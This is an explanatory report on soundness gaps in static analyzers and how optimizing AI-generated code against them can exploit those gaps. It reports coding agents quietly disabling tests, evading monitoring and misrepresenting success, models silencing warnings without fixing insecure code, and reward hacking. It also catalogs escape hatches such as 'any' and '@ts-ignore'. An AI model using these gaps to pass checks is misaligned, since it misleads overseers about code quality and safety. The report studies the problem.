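# Soundness gaps in static analyzers and the optimization of AI-generated code

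## What does a clean report from a static analyzer promise?

A static analyzer is a program that checks other code for faults without running it. Compilers have analyzed code this way since the early 1960s, at first to produce faster code. Programmers now also use static analysis to find bugs, and code editors use it to show, for example, which functions call which. Type checkers are static analyzers that check that a program never makes errors such as treating a piece of text as a number. Program verifiers, another kind, check code against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee.

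Developers of code-writing AI models also use static analyzers to select training data, to score models during training and to send a model's mistakes back to it for correction. All three uses favour code on which the analyzer reports nothing, so it matters what a clean report guarantees.

A test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), a textbook, gives a small C program full of memory errors that occur only when a user starts it with exactly 42 arguments, a number a tester would have to guess. A static analyzer analyzes the code for all inputs at once, which requires it to approximate.

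### Soundness, false positives and false negatives

Take an analyzer that looks for divisions by zero, and give it this program:

```
d = 1
if check():
    d = 0
print(10 / d)
```

The analyzer does not run `check()`, so in general it cannot determine which branch the `if` will take. It follows both, computes that `d` may be 1 or 0 on the last line, and reports a possible division by zero. This is called over-approximation, because the analysis covers every possible run and perhaps some impossible ones. An analyzer is sound if it never misses a fault of the kind it checks for, in any possible run of the program. When a sound analyzer reports nothing, no input can trigger a fault of that kind.

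If `check()` never returns true, the reported fault cannot occur, and the report is a false positive. If `check()` sometimes returns true, but the analyzer skips its body and assumes it always returns false, the analyzer reports nothing and the program can still crash. This missed fault is a false negative. Sound analyzers have no false negatives, by definition, but they can have any number of false positives, so an analyzer that warned about every division in every program would be sound but useless.

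No analyzer can avoid both kinds of error. If `check()` reads three integers and returns true when their cubes add up to 42, the warning is correct only if such integers exist. That question was open from 1954 until 2019, when a search using more than a million hours of computing found an answer. An analyzer that was always right about division by zero would have had to solve it.

One more change to `check()` makes perfect analysis impossible. If `check()` runs another program and returns true once that program ends, the division by zero happens exactly when the other program finishes. A perfect analyzer could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to essentially every interesting question about what programs do. Møller and Schwartzbach prove that even an analyzer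 that only has to handle programs that halt on every input cannot always decide whether a program may fail. Every analyzer therefore misses some failures or raises some false alarms, and its designers choose which kind of error to accept.

The word "sound" causes some confusion, because people who build testing tools use it in the opposite sense. Smaragdakis, in the lecture slides *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces both senses to one definition from logic, that an analysis is sound if all its claims are true. A bug finder's claim is that the bugs it lists are real, so a sound one has no false positives. A verifier's claim is that there are no bugs beyond those it lists, so a sound one has no false negatives. For static analyzers, "sound" usually has the verifier's meaning. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, define soundness as the ability to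 detect all possible errors "of a certain class", so a sound report on division by zero does not rule out passwords leaking into a log file.

### The soundiness manifesto

So far this describes an ideal. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2015) is a short manifesto about what practical tools do instead. The ten researchers who wrote it, including the Møller of the textbook, said they knew of no realistic whole-program analyzer that did not make unsound choices on purpose. A whole-program analyzer follows data through the entire program, including memory that its parts share. The paper treats type systems separately because a type checker can mostly look at one piece of code at a time, though it notes that TypeScript's type system is also unsound.

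They observed that the unsoundness follows a pattern. A typical tool has a sound core, which over-approximates the common features of the language, as in the example above. Its makers deliberately leave out certain other features, which are well known to specialists. For those features the analysis, in the manifesto's words, "pretends perfectly possible behaviors cannot happen". For example, JavaScript's `eval` function runs a piece of text as code, and an analyzer that can't work out the text in advance may treat the call as doing nothing. The manifesto's table of ignored features also lists some uses of pointers in C and C++, and in Java both reflection (a program looking up its own parts by name while it runs) and calls to native code. The manifesto coined the word "soundy" for such tools, to distinguish them from tools whose makers never aimed at soundness.

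They argue that the alternative is worse. A designer could handle `eval` soundly by assuming that it might do anything. But then, after each call, any variable it could reach might hold any value, and the tool would warn about nearly everything that followed. Imprecision also slows the analysis, which has to compute and store enormous sets of possibilities. Smaragdakis later described an analysis of Java programs that shows roughly how much soundness can limit a tool. It draws a conclusion only where it can guarantee it, and it reached conclusions for about 40 percent of the variables in realistic programs.

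Livshits and colleagues called the ignored features nearly ubiquitous, and wrote that very few JavaScript programs above a certain size manage without `eval`. They defended the omissions by arguing that most users can live with them. A bug finder that misses some bugs still finds others. This argument is reasonable for users who read warnings and want working programs. Livshits and colleagues did not consider a code writer who benefits whenever the tool reports nothing, and in 2015 they had little reason to.

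"In Defense of Soundiness" asked for disclosure in return. Papers about soundy tools should explain what the unsoundness implies in general and measure its effect on the programs under study. The paper suggested comparing an analyzer's results with what programs do when they run, and called on the research community to draw up guidelines for each language. It criticized the way caveats at the time tended to appear as asides in a section on implementation, if at all.

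*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, found 99 papers that explicitly discuss their tools' limitations. If there is roughly one paper per tool, well over half do not. Of the papers surveyed, 29 mention missing language features and 21 mention dynamic features such as reflection. Many more tools probably have these gaps but do not report them in their papers.

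The manifesto is an expert opinion piece with no count of its own, but nothing in the survey suggests that its description is out of date. Many everyday tools aim for less than soundiness. Semgrep and Bandit, two popular security checkers, work mainly by matching code against a list of rules, and they report nothing where no rule matches. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran both on programs that three language models had written for a benchmark called SecEvalPlus. Depending on the model, between 62 and 87 percent of the working programs failed a security test. The two tools together flagged at most 5.6 percent of those insecure programs. A clean report from them was close to worthless on these tasks, and exotic language features weren't needed to cause the misses.

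### How a model's code comes to fit a tool

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to optimize code against an analyzer. A model writes many programs, some procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from running tests, which is slow and often gives zero to every attempt at a hard problem. A static check is faster. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four fairly small models with five different rewards, one at a time. In their assessment, static checking alone beat test execution for three of the four models, though for one of these the margins were tiny, and it cut training time by up to half for some models. They graded the results with tests, so where static checking raised scores, the models had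 become better at writing code that works.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard example, from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Researchers trained a program to play it, using the game's points as the reward because they assumed that points would go with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

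The program only maximized the number its designers had given it, which was a poor measure of what they wanted. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes the general point that training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution. If the reward is for a clean report, a program whose fault the analyzer misses gets the same reward as a program without the fault.

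Developers can also skip the reward and keep only the samples that pass. For *Infinite-Instruct* (2025), a method for producing training data, a language model wrote answers to programming questions, and the researchers discarded every question and answer in which a static checker found a serious error. About 10,000 of 100,000 answers had problems such as wrong indentation. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) likewise runs every sample through a compiler or static checker for its language. Other filters work on existing code. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, scored Python files with the checker pylint and dropped those below 7 out of 10, leaving 24.1 million of 36.7 million samples. Models trained on the remaining files did slightly better on coding tests. Unlike reinforcement learning, a single pass through a filter gives the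 model no chance to try variations and learn which ones pass, but it still lets through whatever the tool fails to flag.

The remaining method, the repair loop, does not change the model. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes code, a checker examines it, and the model uses the checker's complaints to revise the code until it passes. The checker may be a compiler, a set of tests or a static analyzer. The loop still favors code that the checker doesn't complain about, because it ends when there are no complaints left.

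Lunghi and colleagues measured the effect of such selection. They fed analyzer warnings to three models, either between drafts or while the models were still writing the code, and used a set of tasks called RiskyPy on which analyzers are known to raise alarms. Testing four methods on three models gave twelve comparisons with unguided code. The share of programs that worked and drew no warnings rose significantly in all twelve, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and was secure, according to a separate judge, rose significantly in only two.

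That difference should be read cautiously, because the judge was itself a language model and even the study's two human experts agreed about security only two times in three. The judge considered about half of the flagged working programs secure, and clearing a false alarm doesn't make a program safer. Some drafts also lost their warnings but stopped working. The researchers labeled a program "Silenced" if it still worked and no longer triggered the rule in question but remained insecure. On RiskyPy, roughly a tenth of the cases they examined fell into this category. They treat that figure as an upper bound because it includes programs with a second, unrelated weakness, and they caution that the label doesn't necessarily mean a model hid anything. The study does establish that an analyzer is a poor way to assess code that has already been revised to satisfy it.

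### Unmodelled features, escape hatches and disabling the check

Even when a tool has a rule for a fault, it can produce a clean report on code containing that fault in three different ways.

Unmodelled features, which the manifesto describes, are parts of a language, such as reflection or native code, whose effects the analyzer ignores or only partly follows. If the zero in the program above reached `d` through such a feature, the analyzer would still compute that `d` is 1. The code would be ordinary and legal, and the analyzer would be working as its makers intended.

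An escape hatch is a construct in the language or tool that switches off checking in one place. Examples include TypeScript's "any" type and comments that suppress warnings. Programmers need escape hatches because checkers produce false positives, which a person can sometimes recognize. The resulting gap in checking is deliberate, and anyone reading the code can see where it is.

Disabling the check means changing what the tool runs on, or whether it runs, without changing the code. An agent that can edit a project's settings can do this, but a model that only returns text hardly can.

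The evidence for each of these differs, though people often lump them together as cheating. Disabling the check leaves traces in the record of an agent's actions, which researchers have examined. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and reports severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2 percent of them, and of misrepresenting success in about as many. In some sessions, agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly did so. Those cases involved tests rather than static analyzers, but it is hard to see why an agent willing to disable one would not disable the other.

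Escape hatches are even easier to study, because anyone can count them in the finished code, but much of the evidence is still anecdotal. In *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types*, a Haskell programmer reports that models often add instructions to suppress warnings from the language's strict type checker. We can't tell from one person's experience how common this is, or whether training against a checker contributed to it.

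For unmodelled features the position is almost the reverse. The gaps are about as well documented as anything in the field, since the people who build the tools acknowledge them. But a model's use of a gap is hard to recognize, because thousands of programmers use features such as reflection for good reasons. To find out whether models optimized against these tools learn to use the gaps, a researcher needs another way of finding the faults and a comparison with what the same model wrote before optimization. Faulty code with a clean report is not enough evidence, as human programmers have been producing that for decades. The optimization would have to make faults more common in code that uses the unmodelled features, or at least make them a larger share of the faults that remain.

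## Which program behaviour do whole-program analyzers miss?

A whole-program analyzer has to work out which functions can call which others before it can check anything that passes between them. It records the result in a call graph, which has a node for every function and an edge from each caller to each function it may call. Many of an analyzer's gaps come from edges missing from this graph.

Suppose the `main` function of a web application reads a customer's name from a request and passes it to `search`, which puts the name into a database query. The analyzer starts at the entry points, the functions where execution can begin, in this case `main`. It finds the call in `main`, adds an edge from `main` to `search` and puts `search` on a list of functions to analyze next. It works through the list in the same way until the list is empty. It also tracks data along the edges, following arguments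 into the called function and results back to the caller. In an injection attack, an attacker types database commands into a form. A checker for these attacks marks the name as untrusted where it enters the program, follows it along the edges and warns if it reaches a query.

If the analyzer misses the call, `search` never gets onto the list, so the analyzer treats it as dead code and does not check it for injection, division by zero or anything else. If some other call leads to `search`, the analyzer does examine the body, but it does not track the untrusted name into it, so the query looks safe. Functions that `search` calls can be missed in the same way. A missing edge can also cause a false positive if the missed function is the one that validates the input, as Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) point out in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*.

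In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) used the code analysis tool Joern to build a call graph of asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions. In the graph, 123 of the program's 134 functions were unreachable, but 113 of those 123 executed when the researchers ran the program. Adding four missing edges to the graph made 50 of the 113 reachable. Three of the four edges belonged to the code that looks up the command a user has typed and runs the matching class.

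They chose asciinema because Joern's graph disagreed with one that people had built by hand, so 113 out of 123 is not a typical error rate. It does show how a few missing edges can affect later checks. A security scanner had produced six warnings for asciinema and a second program. Five of them were in functions that ran but that the graph marked as unreachable, so a tool that hides warnings about unreachable code would have hidden those five.

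### Dynamic dispatch is not the problem

Analyzers can handle dynamic dispatch soundly, although people often blame it for these gaps. In an object-oriented language, the call `shape.draw()` runs different code depending on whether `shape` is a circle or a square, which may only become clear when the program runs. Class-hierarchy analysis takes the declared type of `shape`, lists every subclass and adds a call-graph edge to each version of `draw`. It adds edges that no run will ever use, but it misses none that a run could use, provided the analyzer has all the classes.

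Points-to analysis is more precise. It follows objects from where the program creates them and computes which objects each variable may refer to. If the program only creates circles, `shape.draw()` gets one edge. This is also sound, as long as the analysis covers every place where objects come from. If `shape` comes from code that the analyzer doesn't cover, the set of possible objects is empty and the call gets no edges. Class-hierarchy analysis would still find the right `draw` from the declared type, unless the class itself was missing.

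*Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) compared call graphs with the calls programs made when they ran. For Batik, a Java library for vector graphics, the class-hierarchy graph built by the OPAL analysis framework had 5 million edges. It included 93 percent of the observed calls, but fewer than 1 percent of its edges appeared in the runs. OPAL's points-to graph had only about 129,000 edges, and 22 percent of them appeared in the runs, but it included just 58 percent of the observed calls.

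### Java reflection, step by step

Java programmers use reflection for plug-ins, for example, where a configuration file gives the name of the class to load. In simplified form, the usual pattern is:

```
name   = ...                      // some piece of text
cls    = Class.forName(name)
obj    = cls.newInstance()
method = cls.getMethod("run")
method.invoke(obj)
```

If `name` is "Printer", the second line returns an object that describes the class `Printer`. The third line creates a `Printer` from that description, the fourth looks up its method `run`, and the last line calls the method. This executes `Printer.run`, although no line creates a `Printer` or calls `run` directly. To add the correct edge, an analyzer has to work out the class, the object and the method.

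It can do this when the text is a constant in the program. *More Sound Static Handling of Java Reflection*, by Smaragdakis, Balatsouras and colleagues, describes the standard method, which Livshits and others developed. String analysis finds that `name` can be "Printer". A class with that name exists, so `cls` may refer to its description, `obj` may refer to a new `Printer`, and the last line gets an edge to `Printer.run`.

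In real programs these five lines may be spread across distant functions, so the analyzer needs points-to analysis to follow `cls` and `obj` between them. Points-to analysis also needs the results of the reflection analysis, because the new object and the new edge carry further data, perhaps including names for other reflective calls. The two analyses therefore run together until neither produces new results.

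If `name` comes from a configuration file, the command line or the network, no constant reaches the second line, and the analyzer can't tell which class the program will load. Assuming that it might load any class would be sound but, as with `eval`, far too imprecise, and Smaragdakis and colleagues knew of no practical framework for Java that handled reflection soundly. A typical tool instead assumes that an unresolved call returns nothing, so `cls` and `obj` refer to nothing and the last line gets no call-graph edge. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (Li, Tan and Xue, 2017) explains that the analysis then loses both the call and the data that the call would have carried into the method.

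Java programs often select reflection targets using strings that an analyzer can't determine. Li and colleagues inspected 1,423 places where 16 Java programs use reflection. Only 49 percent of the strings that selected a target were constants, and 55 percent of the class names came from sources that the researchers couldn't determine from the code.

Smaragdakis and colleagues showed that an analyzer can recover some of these cases from hints elsewhere in the program. If a later line converts `obj` to the type `Event`, the class must have been `Event` or one of its subclasses, because otherwise the conversion would fail. The analyzer can then add those classes to the possible results of the second line. When a program joins a fixed prefix to an unknown ending, the analyzer can also consider every class or method whose name begins with that prefix.

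The researchers tested their analysis of reflection on ten Java programs, comparing each call graph with a run on standard inputs. For the programming environment Eclipse, matching parts of names reduced the missing calls between the application's own methods from about 29,100 to 9,800. For a text-indexing program, working backwards from conversions and similar hints recovered all 302 such calls, but 148 calls into libraries were still missing. These gains are large, but the researchers aim to handle only the well-behaved reflection in "regular, non-adversarial programs". Programmers leave such hints because they have no reason to leave them out, and it is unclear whether the hints would survive in code optimized to avoid warnings.

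A single unresolved class name can also leave a library's core methods out of a call graph. Helm and colleagues analyzed Xerces, a library for reading XML files, in a set-up where a system setting names the class to use and Java's own library creates it by reflection. None of the points-to analyses they tried could resolve the name, and the resulting graphs contained none of Xerces's core methods. A checker built on one of these graphs would miss any faults in that code. The class-hierarchy graphs contained about 99 percent of the core methods that ran.

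### Loaded classes, native code, `eval` and callbacks

Even if an analyzer knows the name of a dynamically loaded class, it may have no code to examine, because a program can download the class from a server while it runs. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) note in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* that existing static analyzers cannot account for such code.

Native code is code that a Java program calls but that is written in another language, such as C. An analyzer that reads only Java cannot examine these functions, so it misses any calls they make back into Java and any objects they create. When Java code later makes an ordinary method call on one of these objects, a points-to analysis has no record of the object and leaves the call out of the call graph. Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020), in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, found that objects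 created or accessed through native code were one of the two main causes of missed calls in real Java programs. The other was calls that the Java runtime makes by itself. Reflective method calls were not among the main causes.

JavaScript's `eval` causes a more extreme version of the reflection problem, because an unknown string passed to it can be any program, including one that defines new functions with no nodes in the call graph. An unknown class name in a reflective call refers to only one class, often from a list the analyzer already has.

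An Android app mostly waits for the Android framework to call its methods, for instance when the user taps a button. These framework callbacks involve neither unknown text nor a foreign language. Samhi and colleagues illustrate them with a class `MyTask`, which extends the framework's `AsyncTask`. The programmer writes `doInBackground`, which does slow work, and `onPostExecute`, which displays the result. The app's main screen creates a `MyTask` object and calls `myTask.execute()`.

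The app doesn't define `execute`, which `MyTask` inherits from the framework. The inherited method runs `doInBackground` and then `onPostExecute`, though no line in the app calls either. An analyzer could find these calls by analyzing the framework along with the app, but the framework is so large that tools often leave it out. FlowDroid, which detects data leaks, uses hand-picked lists of callbacks, among other techniques. Such lists are hard to keep complete, and apps built with Flutter or Unity add more frameworks with their own callbacks.

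Malware authors have already used this gap. The Android malware family Scylla starts its harmful code through one of the framework's scheduling services, and only 4 of the 13 tools that Samhi and colleagues tried on it could trace a path to that code.

### Gaps from engineering choices

Other gaps come from the need to limit the work. Analyzers often replace library code with a model, a short description of what the library does with data. A model of a list might specify that anything put into the list can later come out of it. If a model is missing, the analyzer loses track of the data. In one case that Rafieian and colleagues traced, the WALA framework had no model for maps, which store values under keys, so the analyzer lost track of an object put into a map and missed an ordinary call on it.

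A model can also overstate what a function does. A sanitizer is a function that makes untrusted data safe, for example by neutralizing special characters. Injection checkers typically have a list of sanitizers, assume that they work, and stop treating data as untrusted once it has passed through one. If a sanitizer has a bug, or if it removes characters that are dangerous in a web page but not those that are dangerous in a database query, the checker reports nothing. Comparing call graphs with real runs cannot reveal this gap, because the call graph has no missing edges.

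Analyzers also work within limits on time and memory. Smaragdakis and colleagues use a type conversion as a hint only if at most five classes fit it, because a vaguer hint would give the analysis too many possibilities to consider. Even so, all three of their more thorough settings failed to finish within 90 minutes on Jython, a version of Python that runs on Java. Seven of the 13 tools in the Android study have a cruder limit and read only an app's main code file, although a large app can have several.

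A timeout is detectable unless the surrounding software treats an empty report as a clean one. The tool's warnings do not show limits like the five-class rule and the unread files.

### How much do Android analyzers miss?

Samhi and colleagues made the largest measurement of these gaps. They took 1,000 recent apps, inserted a logging instruction at the start of every method, and ran each app for five minutes with a program that generates random taps and other inputs. They also built call graphs of the same apps with 13 open-source analyzers, running some analyzers with several algorithms. Any method that ran but was not in a call graph was one the analyzer had missed.

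On average, the tools missed 61 percent of the methods that ran, and even the best class-hierarchy tools missed at least 40 percent. The main comparison covers only the 126 apps that every tool finished analyzing, which were probably simpler than the rest. Several of the tools are also closely related, and three of these missed exactly the same total number of methods, so the average effectively counts some call graphs more than once.

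The more precise call graphs missed more executed methods. FlowDroid missed 1,294 per app with class-hierarchy analysis and 1,965 with its points-to algorithm. Samhi and colleagues couldn't determine whether the precise algorithms or their implementations caused the difference. Empty points-to sets would produce this pattern, as they did in the Xerces example. However, Sui and colleagues found that adding precision made little difference to how many calls an analysis missed in ordinary Java programs. The effect of precision may therefore depend on which kind a tool adds and how much of a program's data comes from outside the analyzed code.

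Tools designed to close particular gaps brought almost no improvement. DroidRA, which extends FlowDroid to resolve reflective calls, missed 1,295 methods per app, while FlowDroid missed 1,294. With the points-to algorithm, DroidRA missed 1,933 and FlowDroid missed 1,965. Reflection probably caused few of the misses in these apps, so these results don't show that DroidRA handles it badly. Samhi and colleagues also checked a list of callbacks that EdgeMiner, an earlier project, had extracted from the Android framework. The list contained only 379 of the roughly 1.08 million methods that ran. It may help more than this count suggests, because the count excludes everything those 379 methods call in turn.

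The researchers attribute much of the problem to callbacks and other methods that run without being called by the app's own code. The analyzers missed about a third of these methods, and those misses made up a fifth of the total. The study describes the other four fifths as methods reached through such callbacks. But by its definitions, that is true of every other method that runs, including those the analyzers found, so it is unclear how many misses resulted from a missed callback and how many had a separate cause.

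The runs covered on average only 8 percent of an app's methods, with a median of 4 percent. Samhi and colleagues argue that their result is therefore a lower bound, since longer runs could only uncover more misses. That is correct for the number of missed methods but not for the percentage, because the code that didn't run might be easier or harder to analyze than the code that did.

Helm and colleagues proved how far such a percentage can be off. Let *r* be the share of the observed behaviour that the call graph includes, and *c* the share of all possible behaviour that the runs covered. The graph then includes at least *r* × *c* and at most 1 − (1 − *r*) × *c* of all possible behaviour. For an app where the analyzer missed 61 percent of the observed behaviour and the runs covered 8 percent of all possible behaviour, *r* is 0.39 and *c* is 0.08, so the bounds are 0.03 and 0.95. By this arithmetic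 alone, the analyzer might miss between 5 and 97 percent of what the app can do.

The ends of that range are unlikely, since they would require the analyzer to include all of the unobserved code or none of it. Samhi and colleagues saw no correlation between coverage and the share of misses across the 126 apps. Still, five minutes of random taps probably run a lot of start-up code, where frameworks are especially active, so the 61 percent best describes the code that runs in the first few minutes of use.

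### Measurements for Java, Python and JavaScript

Analyzers seem to miss much less behaviour in ordinary Java programs. Sui and colleagues ran real programs using each program's existing tests and automatically generated ones, and found a median recall (the share of observed behaviour that the static call graph includes) of 0.884. Turning on the best available support for dynamic features raised the median to 0.935 but made the analysis much slower. Helm and colleagues caution that tests can distort such figures, because they may start in parts of a program that are not reachable from where the static analysis starts.

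*DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) compared call graphs from the tool PyCG with test runs of 39 Python projects. PyCG's graphs included only 49 percent of the calls that occurred. However, 59 percent of the missing functions were methods of Python's built-in types, such as the one that strips spaces from text. About another 12 percent of the mismatches arose because PyCG and the tool that recorded the test runs gave the same function different names. Missing a call to a built-in method hides none of the project's own code, so the gap that matters for most checks is considerably smaller than 51 percent. PyCG produced no graph for 11 further projects because it crashed or ran out of time or memory.

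Analyzers look better on small test programs than on real applications. PyCG passed 103 of 112 tests that each exercise one language feature, but according to Helm and colleagues, its recall on five real applications was only 70 percent. Mishandling one feature fails only one test, but in a real program it can make the analyzer miss all the code reached through that feature.

*Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) examines why an analyzer misses calls in web applications built on frameworks. The researchers first had to repair the analyzer's models of built-in functions. After that, the largest cause, at 70 percent, was dynamic property access, which JavaScript programmers use routinely. The program computes the name of an object's property while it runs, and that property may hold a function, so a string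 can determine what the program calls, as in Java reflection.

The missing calls in asciinema were just as ordinary. Many went through classes or functions that the program stored in a variable and called later. Others were not visible in the text, because in Python a `with` block or reading a property can run a method implicitly. Code-writing models have learned from large amounts of code like this, so they will produce it even without optimization against an analyzer. Optimization could reach a gap just by making some of these common patterns more frequent.

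## How can code opt out of type checking?

Whole-program analyzers miss code mainly because it uses features they can't analyze. Type checkers also have deliberate escape hatches. Using one often takes a single word or symbol, and sometimes requires no extra code.

### Gradual typing and `any`

A type checker compares the type of each value with the type the surrounding code expects. Traditional statically typed languages apply this check to the whole program. But JavaScript and Python programmers had already written a great deal of code without type declarations, and a checker that required declarations everywhere would have been impractical for them. Gradual typing lets them add types to one part of a program at a time. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript this way, and O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Unsoundness and the any Type* calls gradual typing essential for moving existing JavaScript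 projects to TypeScript bit by bit.

Checked and unchecked code have to exchange values, so the checker needs a type for values it has no information about, which in TypeScript is `any`. According to *Everyday Types*, a chapter of the official TypeScript handbook, a variable of type `any` accepts every value, and a variable of every other type accepts an `any` value. The first rule is harmless, but the second lets code opt out of type checking, because the program can use an unknown value as a number without testing that it is one. For example, assigning text directly to a number variable is an error, but assigning it to an `any` variable and from there to the number variable is not.

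The following program reads an order that arrives as text:

```
const order = JSON.parse(text);
const quantity: number = order.quantity;
const total = quantity + 1;
console.log(total.toFixed(2));
```

`JSON.parse` converts JSON text into a value of type `any`, because the value could be anything. Reading a property of an `any` value gives another `any`, so the checker accepts the second line, which declares `quantity` a number. It then treats `total` as a number too. Numbers have a `toFixed` method, which formats them with a fixed number of decimals, so the checker reports no error.

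If the sender puts quotation marks around the quantity, as in `{"quantity": "3"}`, then `quantity` holds text. JavaScript's `+` joins text, so `total` becomes the text "31" instead of the number 4 the programmer expected. Text has no `toFixed` method, so the program crashes on the last line, two lines after the false declaration. Without that last line, the program would not crash and might ship 31 items.

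After the second line, the checker resumes its work, but it assumes the wrong type for `quantity`. It would report an error if the program used `quantity` as text, although that would succeed for this input.

The `any` type enters these four lines through the declaration of `JSON.parse`, which comes with TypeScript, so searching the project for `any` would not find this gap. The type also spreads. In Python, where it is spelled `Any`, values derived from an `Any` value usually have type `Any` too and can make checking less effective across a program, according to *Dynamically typed code* in the manual for mypy, a widely used type checker.

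TypeScript's compiler can also introduce `any` when the programmer gives no type and the compiler can't infer one. A group of strict settings makes it report these cases. Visual Studio Magazine's *TypeScript 6.0 Ships as Final JavaScript-Based Release, Clears Path for Go-Native 7.0* (2026) reports that these settings were optional until TypeScript 6.0, released in March 2026, turned them on by default. The TypeScript team wrote in its proposal that leaving them off in a new project usually seemed to be an accident. The order program still passes because the settings only report an `any` that the compiler introduced, and the one in `JSON.parse` was written explicitly. Version 7.0 followed in July. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) describes it as a faithful port to a faster language, so it checks code faster but has much the same gaps.

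Both languages have a safer type for unknown values. TypeScript's `unknown` and Python's `object` accept every value but permit only operations that work on all values. If `JSON.parse` returned `unknown`, the second line would be an error until the programmer added a check that the quantity was a number. The mypy manual recommends `object` when in doubt, and tells programmers to "only switch to using Any if you get a type checker complaint". A person can consider whether the complaint is justified before switching, but a repair loop that runs until the complaints stop can finish quickly by switching to `Any`.

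### Assertions and ignore comments

A programmer can use a type assertion to tell the checker what type a value has. The TypeScript handbook gives the example of looking up a web page element by its name. The checker can only establish that the result is some page element, but the programmer may know that it is a canvas, an area for drawing. Adding `as HTMLCanvasElement` makes the checker treat it as one.

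The TypeScript compiler removes type assertions from the JavaScript it produces, so nothing checks them while the program runs. In Java, a wrong conversion between classes normally stops the program on that line, but a wrong assertion in TypeScript has no effect until later code depends on it, as with the quantity above.

The compiler only accepts a type assertion that changes a type to a more specific or less specific version of itself, so a programmer can't directly assert that "hello" is a number. This rule also blocks some valid conversions, and for those the handbook suggests asserting twice, first to `any` and then to the intended type. Because the same workaround also allows invalid conversions, the rule catches little besides accidental mistakes.

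Programmers often use type assertions on data from outside the program. A guide by the software company Convex includes a one-line assertion of a parsed settings file's type, but recommends validating values first where possible.

An exclamation mark after an expression asserts that the value is not missing. JavaScript represents missing values as `null` or `undefined`, and calling a method on either one crashes the program. Under its strict settings, TypeScript requires the program to test a value that might be missing before using it. Writing `x!.toFixed()` skips the test, and the program crashes if `x` is missing.

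Programmers can also leave the types alone and hide the error with a `@ts-ignore` comment, which makes the compiler ignore errors on the next line. In an example from University of Waterloo course notes, a variable starts as the number 123 and then has the text "hello" added to it. The comment hides the error, and the checker still treats the variable as a number. Readers can compare an assertion's specific claim with the rest of the program, whereas an ignore comment covers every type error on the next line, including errors introduced years later.

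### What mypy leaves unchecked by default

A Python programmer can opt a function out of mypy's checks by leaving out type annotations, since mypy's *Getting started* explains that the tool does not check unannotated functions by default. The guide's example is a function `greeting` that takes a name and returns "Hello " followed by that name. Calling it with the number 123 crashes the program, but mypy reports nothing. Once the programmer declares that `name` is a string, mypy reports the bad call and also begins to check the body of the function.

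According to the manual, new users should expect few or no errors when they first run mypy on existing code, and this is a feature because a team can add annotations gradually. This default is sensible for a large old project, but it means that a clean report on a file without annotations is almost no evidence that the file's types are correct. Incomplete annotations leave smaller gaps. For example, if a programmer declares a parameter as a list without specifying the element type, mypy gives the elements type `Any`.

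Mypy's default for libraries is stricter. When a program imports a library without type information, mypy reports an error, and for some libraries it suggests installing a stub package, which contains type declarations for the library but none of its code. A setting turns these errors off, and values from the library can then enter the program as `Any`. Stub packages, like the library models that whole-program analyzers use, can be wrong. If a declaration doesn't match what the library does, the checker will accept wrong code or reject correct code.

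Strict mode reports functions without annotations and adds other checks. According to the mypy manual, a program that passes it will "basically never" have a type error when it runs, unless the programmer explicitly circumvents the tool. That exception includes most of the constructs described so far.

### Unsafe Rust

Rust is a programming language for work close to the hardware, such as operating systems. In C, an older language for such work, a program can read past the end of a list or use memory it has already given back, and attackers often exploit these errors. Rust's compiler rejects programs that might contain them. Its borrow checker tracks references, which give code access to data stored elsewhere. For example, it makes sure that while one piece of code can change some data, no other code holds a reference to that data.

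Some code can't follow these rules, so a programmer may mark a block as `unsafe`. The official Rust textbook lists five operations that such a block permits:

- reading or writing through a raw pointer, a memory address that the compiler does not check
- calling a function that is itself marked unsafe, which includes most functions written in C
- using a global variable that the program can change
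- implementing an unsafe trait, a set of methods with some guarantee that the compiler can't verify
- reading a field of a union, a piece of memory that can hold values of different types

All other checks stay on in an `unsafe` block, including the borrow checker. Klabnik's *You can't "turn off the borrow checker" in Rust* sets out to correct programmers who sometimes say otherwise. If two ordinary references conflict, the compiler still rejects them. This makes `unsafe` much narrower than `any`, which removes nearly every check on a value.

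Mistakes have worse consequences, however. Misusing one of the five operations can cause undefined behaviour, which means the language sets no limits on what the program does. It may crash, or it may continue with corrupted data.

Programmers usually wrap unsafe code in a function that other code can call without using `unsafe`. For example, the standard library's `split_at_mut` divides a list into two parts that a program can change independently. This is harmless because the parts don't overlap, but the borrow checker rejects it because it treats them as two mutable references to the same list. The function therefore checks that the dividing point lies within the list, then creates the two parts in an unsafe block.

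The compiler can't verify that such a wrapper is correct. Rust's *Working with Unsafe*, a chapter of the official guide to unsafe code, shows how easily one can fail. In simplified form, its example is a function that fetches one element of a list:

```
if position < length:
    unsafe: read the element, with no further check
else:
    return nothing
```

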